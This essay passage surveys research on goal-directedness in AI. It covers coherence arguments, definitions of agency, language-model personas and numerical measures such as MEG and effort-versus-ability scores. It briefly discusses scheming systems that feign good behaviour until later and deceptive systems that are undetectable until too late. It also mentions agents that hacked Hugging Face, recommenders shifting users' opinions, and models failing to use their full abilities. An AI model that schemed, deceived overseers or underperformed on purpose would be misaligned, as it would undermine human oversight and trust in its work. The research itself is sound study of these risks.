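Coherence can make a system goal-directed only if it constrains something besides outward behaviour, and Grace argues that it does. She describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. An observer could invent a utility function for either car, but the second will probably drive off once its occupants settle their argument.

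Her example closer to AI is an assistant that buys someone a gym membership. It agrees to $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 for access that excludes the morning classes, a dollar more than the original price. We could interpret this sequence of deals as exactly what the assistant wanted. But if it has separate preferences for membership, better membership and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is losing money it wants to keep and has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and if they don't, more consistent competitors may displace it.

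Grace expects a system that becomes more coherent to resemble the old one with less internal conflict. If it was indifferent between paying ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than start to care strongly about one exact sequence of purchases. If it stops working for an outcome at one moment and against it the next, it will move the world further in the directions it favours. She therefore guesses that becoming more coherent usually makes a system more goal-directed.

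Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. According to AI Impacts, a system corrects itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, is likely to lose enough to make correction worthwhile, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its preferences. Humans meet these conditions only some of the time. In the Allais paradox, many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices, and Grace notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

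In the comments under Grace's essay, she and Shah found that they mostly agreed. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, which means having some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence gives a system that weakly has goals a reason to become one that strongly has them. He had been disputing the inference that an intelligent system has goals even weakly. Grace thought the pressure to become strongly goal-directed probably disappears if a system has no goals at all. Shah gave GPT-3, an early large language model, as a doubtful case because he questioned whether one could accurately say that it cared about anything.

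Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, commented that the whole discussion lacked an account of what it means for a real system to be an expected utility maximiser. Grace had moved from behaviour to inner preferences, but when she tried to define a preference in a footnote, she again relied on behaviour, namely whether the preference tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. Ngo compared utility to "health points" in a video game, where a character dies when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, which have some connection to real health, but it would be a mistake to conclude that people have them.

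Daniel Kokotajlo answered that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should reason with health points during triage, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a system might help with triage, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points.

Ngo's criticism weakens the claim that systems will become expected utility maximisers in some exact sense. It weakens Grace's modest claim less, since we can see without writing down the gym assistant's utility function that it wastes a dollar a week. But we can see this only because Grace has told us the assistant's preferences. Nobody has a comparably clear list of preferences for a neural network with billions of weights, so it's hard to say whether this pressure applies to one.

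### The missing theorem

Thornley disputes an earlier step, the claim that anything other than an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He found that none of the results usually cited for this claim establishes it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem covers dominated policies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

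That leaves the money pumps, which have to support each axiom separately. The fruit trade supports only transitivity. Thornley concentrates on completeness, which *On The Independence Axiom* counts among the relatively uncontroversial axioms. A woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, even after a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

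A gap in her preferences seems like it could cost her money. Suppose she can take the egg and a dollar, or turn down that offer and then choose between the album and the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg and a dollar to the album, so she may turn down the offer. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so she may then choose the egg, ending up with a dollar less than if she had accepted the first offer.

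But her preferences never force her to do this. She can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has turned down the egg with a dollar, she can't take the egg alone, so she takes the album. Thornley proves that this rule protects her from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and her own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for the other three assume completeness, so they don't work against her either.

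Maximising expected utility also doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids waste. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) finds that Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, usually let a dominated act tie with a better one in expected utility.

Thornley's argument is consistent with Shah's result that every policy maximises some utility function. Shah fits a function to what a system does, using the whole history to explain each action. Thornley asks whether a utility function can represent the system's preferences, and no single ranking can represent preferences that contain a gap.

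One critic in the comments found completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system without it, in a situation that wasn't silly. Thornley replied that he was working on it. He later commented that the question matters because, if the coherence argument fails, developers could try to use incomplete preferences to make agents safer. He has shown that a highly capable agent could have such preferences safely, but not that training would produce them. Incomplete preferences also wouldn't remove the agent's goals, just as the woman with the egg and the album might cross a continent to recover either one.

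### Where the goals would come from

In 2026, a commenter who had written about coherence before started a new exchange under Shah's post, saying that Shah had missed how the argument works. The commenter argued that in almost any reinforcement learning environment where reward depends on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles score badly, so training removes them. Evolution does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. A system could in theory prefer histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. The commenter pointed to the agents that hacked Hugging Face, saying they would have been too incoherent to succeed if they had held arbitrary preferences of this kind.

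Another commenter replied that the argument needs two parts. The first is a reason to think the system cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will pursue instrumental subgoals. Shah's point was that the first part is necessary, because a system might care about something else, such as acting at random without planning. Training on outcomes is a perfectly good reason to think a system cares about them, and this commenter strongly expects powerful future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But it is a separate premise that people train AI this way, and earlier writing on coherence tended to assume it without argument.

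The second commenter's logic is right, and the difference matters because developers don't train only on outcomes. AlphaGo's imitation stage, for instance, did not depend on who won. A network trained to predict the fruit trader would score best by predicting all three swaps every round, and a more capable network would reproduce her circular trades more accurately. Even reinforcement learning removes only the oddities that lower a score. If developers grade a coding agent on whether its program passes the tests, the grading does not select for or against preferences that never affect the tests.

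A capable system will therefore tend to pursue outcomes more consistently if it already cares about them to some degree and if its training, its makers or its own revisions to itself penalize waste. Both conditions are plausible for systems trained heavily on results, and the pressure could be strong. But intelligence alone doesn't make a system care about outcomes, so a capable system without goals remains possible.

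## Where would the line between goal-directed and other systems run?

If capable systems can exist without goals, we need a definition that separates them from goal-directed ones. Under the working definition, a system is goal-directed if steering towards some outcome explains its behaviour well, even when circumstances change. People can accept this and still disagree about what makes an explanation good, which changes count, and where one system ends and another begins. The main proposals base the distinction on a system's behaviour, its inner workings, or how it would respond if its actions had different effects.

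### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the "physical stance", we predict from the laws of physics and the thing's construction. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives examples of where each works better. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The intentional stance works better for AlphaGo's policy network, even though the network doesn't look ahead. A mechanical description of the network consists mostly of a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict a lot.

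Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal combined with a tendency to take the best actions for it. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over the possible devices, and G the same average over the possible agents. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

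They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and the square in front of it, while the agents headed for a balloon, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, G was roughly 940 times D, so it was almost certainly an agent. It was also classed as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the devices explained that route even less well than the agents did. A triangle that ran in circles was almost certainly a device. The method has no third category, so a triangle that moved at random was classed as a device with 92% probability, although neither kind of explanation predicted its moves well.

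The result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept that it is subjective. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further, questioning whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, since the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and nobody has to use any of them. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), argues that research on agency should include thermostats even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack some important property. If this view is correct, we can still ask which description predicts a system best, but we shouldn't expect a natural boundary between agents and other systems.

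Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system has already done. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah also tests whether the goal predicts what the system will do in new situations. A tic-tac-toe program that chooses its moves by search therefore passes, while one that looks them up in a table fails. Shah's test is closer to what the risk arguments depend on, but it is harder to apply. Richard Ngo points out that the intentional stance only helps if we already have some idea which goals to try. We have some idea for people and familiar machines, but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters.

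### Search or a stored goal

Another approach is to draw the line according to how a system works internally. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from "mechanistic" goal-directedness, which depends on how a system represents and uses its goal. Roughly, a system is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. Two systems can behave the same way but differ in this respect, just as two simple computing machines can accept exactly the same inputs when one follows several possible paths at once and the other follows only one.

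Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. Their "optimizer" searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. The complete AlphaGo qualifies, but its policy network alone probably doesn't, although it plays strongly. The route planner also qualifies, since it scores routes by travel time. So does Shah's program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A, which suggests that search alone isn't enough to make a system goal-directed. Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and without an answer it's unclear whether people qualify.

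*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* instead looks for mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal, and proposes finding them by intervening on the system. For example, turning a thermostat's dial changes the stored target, and the room's temperature follows. A structural definition like this would be very useful for safety if engineers could find the equivalent of the dial in a large neural network, because they could then identify a goal before the system acts on it.

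### If its actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese if it heads right is

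0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and its chance if it heads left is 0.3, so it heads right. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change heads left. It also heads left if they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that it goes the wrong way 75% of the time. These responses show that the mouse's choice depends on what the choice would bring about.

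Further experiments can separate the goal from the means. Suppose the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. It would still have reason to respond to a change that directly affects whether its choice brings cheese.

This definition avoids two problems that Kenton and colleagues find in the comparison of agents with devices. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so a method that considers only actual behaviour could classify it as an agent. This definition excludes the rock because it wouldn't change if someone widened the pipe. The second problem is that when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is so simple that no goal could describe it more briefly. With this definition, we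 can still check whether the choice would change if its effects were different.

The definition also excludes most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their weights are fixed after training, so they don't adapt when their actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues do count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Today's language models are harder to exclude, because they can learn from their input that an action's effects have changed. If a coding agent reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can choose another command without any change to its weights.

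Their method can also reveal influence that a system's designers didn't expect. A content recommender might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. One proposed fix is to score the recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. An earlier analysis led by Tom Everitt concluded that this system would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers train it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system recommends. By their definition, the recommender may then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

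### Matters of degree

Ngo doesn't try to draw a single line. In 2020 he proposed six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
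- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: all its parts work towards the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these traits. Ngo considers a satellite navigation system somewhat consequentialist because it sends drivers around congestion. A language model might understand the world in great detail without including itself in that understanding, and so lack self-awareness in this sense. Kenton and colleagues note that Ngo's goal-directed systems, which have these traits, are agentic in a much stronger sense than their own definition requires. They also note that each trait is open to interpretation.

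Scale is especially important for the argument about instrumental subgoals. Ngo gives the example of someone who wants a coffee and could order ten to make it more likely that at least one arrives. Most people wouldn't think of doing this, because they are trying to get a coffee, not to maximise the probability of having one. An AI system that understood its tasks in the same limited way could plan and adapt very well without trying to gain power.

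In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith distinguishes systems by whether their goals are separate from the rest of the system. A clean system has a "goal slot" and an engine of knowledge and reasoning that pursues whatever is in the slot. Training could put a new goal in the slot, and the engine would pursue it just as well. In a messy system, what looks like pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, and nobody can cleanly separate the system's goals from its beliefs and abilities.

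Carlsmith places humans somewhere between explicit planning and habit. People can reason their way through a task they have never seen, but they also take a cookie without deciding to when they walk past the jar. Habits can work better than planning. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules might fail in another market. Training therefore favours explicit planning when the tasks vary widely, and habits when the system has to be quick at a narrow range of them.

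A scheming AI system imitates a well-behaved one for the sake of a later goal. It may not be able to do this perfectly if its values and abilities are mixed together. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who plans to give his wages to animal charities, and Fred loves the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion gets in the way. A scheming system also has to be ready to drop its good behaviour later, so that behaviour can't be entirely habit.

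Scheming may therefore require cleaner goal-directedness than the tasks developers train a system to do. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly enough to win, but Carlsmith says it would need to be much more goal-directed to scheme. A messy system could still be dangerous, since humans are messy and some seek power. Carlsmith also suspects that confusion about goal-directedness may be one of the main ways that discussions of AI alignment have gone wrong.

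### Is behaviour enough?

The researcher Adam Shimi started a debate by arguing that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. He reasoned that we want to use it to predict properties such as safety, which depend only on what a system does. It would therefore make no sense, he argued, to call one system more goal-directed than another if the two always behaved the same way.

One commenter replied that this gets cause and effect backwards, because goals cause behaviour and we don't have to define a cause by its effects. Another doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behave identically but think very differently, except by giving one an infinite lookup table. This commenter thought that such an unrealistic case shouldn't determine how we use the concept, and that knowing how a system thinks is very useful in practice. For example, if we know that AlphaGo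 searches through possible games and that one of its networks alone does not, we can better predict how each will play in positions nobody has seen.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi defends a more modest version. He still thinks that what we care about is a range of possible behaviours, and points out that even a structural definition would have to imply something about how a system behaves. But he accepts that examining a system's structure is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do. He also denies that he is a behaviourist who disregards mental states, since taking the intentional stance means attributing beliefs and desires.

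A reader then raised the problem that a deceptive goal-directed system could temporarily behave in almost any way if doing so helped it achieve its goal later. Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to act on its goal, though he wasn't sure anyone could detect the deception before then. His answer defends a behavioural definition well, because a system's full policy includes what it would do once it no longer needed to pretend. But it doesn't give us a usable test, because we may see only the pretence until it is too late.

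### Where the definitions disagree

A few simple systems show how much depends on the definition.

| System | Does a goal predict its behaviour? | Is there a search or stored goal inside? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but a simple rule does equally well | A stored temperature, but no search | Not by itself |
| Route planner | Yes, within its map | A search with an explicit score | Not if drivers reacted differently to its advice |
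| Lookup table that copies a Go engine | Yes, until the rules change | No | Not by itself |
| Robot that learns its goal from a person | Yes, if we know what the person wants | Depends on the design | Yes, but the method treats it and the person as one agent |
| Language model playing a character | Yes, within one conversation | Hard to tell | Depends on what it can read and do |

Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as on a "knife edge", because the rule "start heating if the temperature is too low" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the target". Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater altered to cool the room. An existing thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together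 with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

The route planner fails the same test, even though it searches explicitly. Suppose drivers began to do the opposite of what it displayed. A system trying to get them home quickly would start displaying bad routes, but the planner would keep displaying the best ones. It finds good routes but doesn't try to make anyone take them. This is why tool AI was supposed to be safer, and a definition based only on search would leave it out.

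The lookup table contains the engine's move for every possible position. Like Shah's tic-tac-toe table, it matches the engine only until the rules change. Nobody could build a complete table for Go, but some real systems resemble one. AlphaGo Zero's network, when used without search, is a compressed record of the kind of moves its search found during training.

Kenton and colleagues also consider an "assistance game", in which a person knows what they want and a robot has to work it out from the person's choices. Both adapt when the effects of their actions change, but because they share a goal, the procedure for identifying agents treats them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. The error would be serious in a safety analysis, where we have to treat the person and the robot separately to find out whether the robot would let the person stop it.

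### Characters that language models play

A language model playing a character is the hardest case, because the character can have goals that the model doesn't seem to share. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises an influential 2023 argument by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that a language model in conversation plays the role of an agent that the prompt describes, and that much of its apparently goal-directed behaviour comes from this role.

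*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI assistants. In this account, a model first learns from text to simulate many different characters. Further training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users mostly talk to. In its summary of the work, *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete explanation. If it is incomplete, an AI model might also have goals that don't belong to any of its characters.

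Even if a character's goals are only simulated, they may have real effects. A model playing a hacker can break into real computers if a scaffold runs the commands it writes, whereas a burglar in a model's story breaks into only an imaginary house.

The character also doesn't fully determine what the model does. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds in which language models played the characters. At each decision, they compared the character's action with what the same model did without the character description. In about three cases out of four, the model's default action was one that the character could plausibly have taken. When the two differed, the model acted more cautiously than the character would have. So two models that play the same ruthless character may differ in how far they go, and we can't learn this from the character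 description alone.

### Which thing has the goal?

We have not yet said what counts as "the system." For a language model, it could be the trained weights, one character, the model with its scaffold, or a group of models. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss a similar question: which part of an AI system, if any, could have a mind. They report that David Chalmers rejects the model itself, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts, and that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that no set of beliefs and desires adequately predicts its behavior. A particular computer isn't a good candidate either, because successive steps of one conversation might run in New York, Texas and California, while each machine handles many other conversations at the same time.

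Beckmann and Butlin defend the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation. Jonathan Birch has objected that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next. They reply that the model also carries forward the results of its earlier internal processing. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st piece of text can draw on 64,000 links to earlier processing (8 attention heads per layer × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). A plan could therefore persist within a conversation without appearing in the text, though this doesn't show that a conversation has a goal.

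To see how much the choice matters, suppose a user asks a language model to play Vera, a travel agent determined to get a client to Lisbon by Friday.

- The weights have no goal of getting anyone to Lisbon. In another conversation, the same weights may be playing someone who is trying to keep the client at home.
- Vera, as a character in this conversation, does have the goal. If the user says that the flight is cancelled, she suggests a train. But she can only produce text, and when the conversation ends, so does her search for a route.
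- A scaffold can make the goal last. It might save "get the client to Lisbon by Friday" in a file, add that sentence to the model's input every hour, and let the model book tickets. The combined system then rebooks a cancelled flight without anyone asking. If a software error removes the sentence, the same weights and the same booking tool stop working towards Lisbon.
- A group can have the goal even if none of its members does. One copy of the model lists connections, another compares prices, a third books whatever it receives, and a fourth reports whether the client has arrived. Each does a fixed job, but together they keep finding new routes until the client gets there.

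*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) focuses on the scaffold for a similar reason. The scaffold controls what information reaches the model at each step, and therefore which parts of an agent's supposed identity can affect its decisions. For example, an instruction to protect privacy can affect a choice only if it is in the model's input when the model makes that choice.

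Parts that only predict can also combine into a system with a goal. In actor-critic, a common form of reinforcement learning, the "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the "actor" just takes the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues show that if we treat the critic as the only agent, we will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the world or its reward, because the critic is trying only to predict accurately. If we treat the two parts as one system, it clearly is trying to affect them. They acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal in their method depends on which variables the analyst includes.

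A safety test therefore has to cover the system that will act, including its scaffold, tools and any other models it works with. Testing the weights is still useful, because the same character can appear in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, then behaved like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated contexts. Weights with no goal of their own could still make a character with a dangerous goal much more likely to appear.

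## Can goal-directedness be measured?

A regulator who wanted stricter rules for goal-directed systems would need to know how goal-directed a given system is, as would a developer comparing a new model with the last one. Kenton and colleagues' definition only separates agents from non-agents, and Ngo's six traits come in degrees but have no units. Since 2024, several groups have proposed numerical measures and tried some of them on language models.

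### Predicting a mouse better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Following Dennett's intentional stance, the paper counts a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues that thing. The example is again a mouse. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, the mouse can tell which, and it makes one move.

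The calculation has four steps:

1. Posit a utility function. Here the mouse gets +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Build a set of imaginary mice that pursue the cheese with varying reliability. For each level of success, use the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.)
3. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts what the real one does.
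4. Subtract the result for someone who guesses by giving every option the same probability.

For a policy π, this gives

MEG(π) = max over β of the average under π of Σ [log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action taken, n is the number of options, and Σ sums over all the decisions. The imaginary mouse π_β has reliability β. In a single decision, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), so it moves at random when β = 0.

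Suppose the real mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor is an imaginary mouse that does the same, with β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's move is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. An imaginary mouse that heads for the cheese 95% of the time would predict the real mouse less well, beating random guessing by only 0.05 nats, because it gives the real mouse's frequent mistakes a probability of just 5%. A real mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or one bit, the maximum for one choice between two options.

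MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A system scores zero for anything it can't affect. Because the score adds up over decisions, longer tasks allow higher scores. A mouse that makes ten such choices and heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores about 2.8 bits, compared with one bit for a mouse that makes a single choice perfectly.

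If nobody knows the goal, researchers can search through many utility functions and keep the one with the highest score. An unrestricted search always succeeds, because a utility function that refers to a system's own actions can fit any behaviour, as Shah's twitching robot showed. MacDermott and colleagues accept that every policy without randomness would then get the maximum score. They therefore have the analyst choose what the utility function may depend on, such as where the mouse ends up. The result then depends heavily on that choice, and the score may be misleadingly low if the analyst leaves out what the system actually pursues.

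Their experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. A simulated agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without going over a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. As the researchers made the agent act at random more often, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero. They then widened the target from one square to as many as four. An optimal agent's score for the true goal fell, because a wide target is easier to hit by accident. But when they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour also fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

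### Ability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell will get a low MEG score however hard it tries to find the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

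A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if that performance is poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues estimate how well a language model would do on a task if it fully used its abilities by breaking the task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five simulated blocks that are each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first give the model a single block to measure and record how far off its final estimate is. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size for every block and stacks the two that seem tallest.

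If towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm, and the model's average 16.5 cm, the model scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Three other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, one command in five goes wrong at random, and passages from Wikipedia interrupt the work.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when the task involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't.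 Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

The scores also differed from task performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but it did no better than the others when it also had to make the plan, so it received a lower score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model, at least in tasks with blocks. All eight models are now out of date, so the results are better evidence of whether effort and ability can differ than of how hard current models try.

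The method assumes that a model shows its full ability on the separate parts, so a model that underperformed equally on the parts and the whole would score close to 1. Everitt and colleagues also measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity instead. A low score can therefore mean that a model pursues no goal very hard or that it pursues a different one, and these two explanations have opposite implications for an argument about scheming.

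### Looking for goals inside a network

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, base their measure on two ways in which a policy might arise. Someone could choose its actions at random, or could choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They define the policy's goal-directedness as

G = P(policy | chosen to suit a reward) / P(policy | chosen at random)

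These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to a new policy having come from a reward, then G = p/(1 − p). For example, p = 0.8 gives G = 4.

They first tried this on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that kept it in the same state. Policies made to maximize a reward did this less often and tended to move to states from which they could reach more other states, as Turner and colleagues' theorems about keeping options open would predict.

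Language models required a looser version. Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, to predict the text of solved maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every fragment of text and others on a single random fragment in each passage. They reasoned that rarer feedback calls for more far-sighted policies. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing its input. Tested on models trained with a different set of maths problems, the classifier correctly ranked those given feedback on one, ten and all fragments.

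A classifier can detect from a model's activations how often the model received feedback, but it's much less clear that this has anything to do with goals. In a game, an agent whose only reward comes at the end has to plan for it, whereas predicting one random fragment of a passage requires no more foresight than predicting every fragment. Xu and Rivera describe their evidence as preliminary and say that a system's true goal-directedness is hard to establish because definitions vary.

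### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested the behaviour and examined the activations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in a simulated maze (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ICML, 2026). The model received a text map of the whole grid, reasoned about it, and chose one step at a time towards a goal square.

The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side. Wall density went from 0, an open grid, to 1, a maze with no loops, in steps of 0.2. The researchers made ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each grid. They ended a run once it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest path.

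The agent took the best available step 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. It did so every time in open grids and 67% of the time in full mazes. Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which makes the route longer or harder to find. The agent's performance didn't change significantly, which suggests it was responding to the task's layout and hadn't just learned to prefer certain directions.

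They next placed a locked door across the route, so that the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken steps in this version were towards the key. In a third version, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% on identical grids without a key.

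The agent could see the whole grid and there was nothing to unlock, so taking a key was not a useful instrumental subgoal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the behaviour is closer to Carlsmith's example of a person who takes a cookie when they pass the jar. A measure based only on the stated goal would count these detours as errors without showing that most of them lead to the same object.

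The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that predict particular information from a model's activations. One probe reconstructed the agent's apparent map of the grid, labelling about 70% of squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but recovered the walls less well. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, labelled 39% of squares correctly on the grids where the first was most accurate, so the model does not seem to store the map in a simple form.

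On average, 58% of the agent's wrong steps would have been right if the grid had matched the map reconstructed from the probe. In many of these cases, the agent may therefore have been heading for the goal but been mistaken about where things were. Some of the agreement could be chance, though, because two of the four possible steps often shorten the route. Averaged over grid sizes, 83% of all steps were optimal on the reconstructed map and 87% on the true one, so the reconstruction is not yet a better guide to the agent's behaviour than the grid itself.

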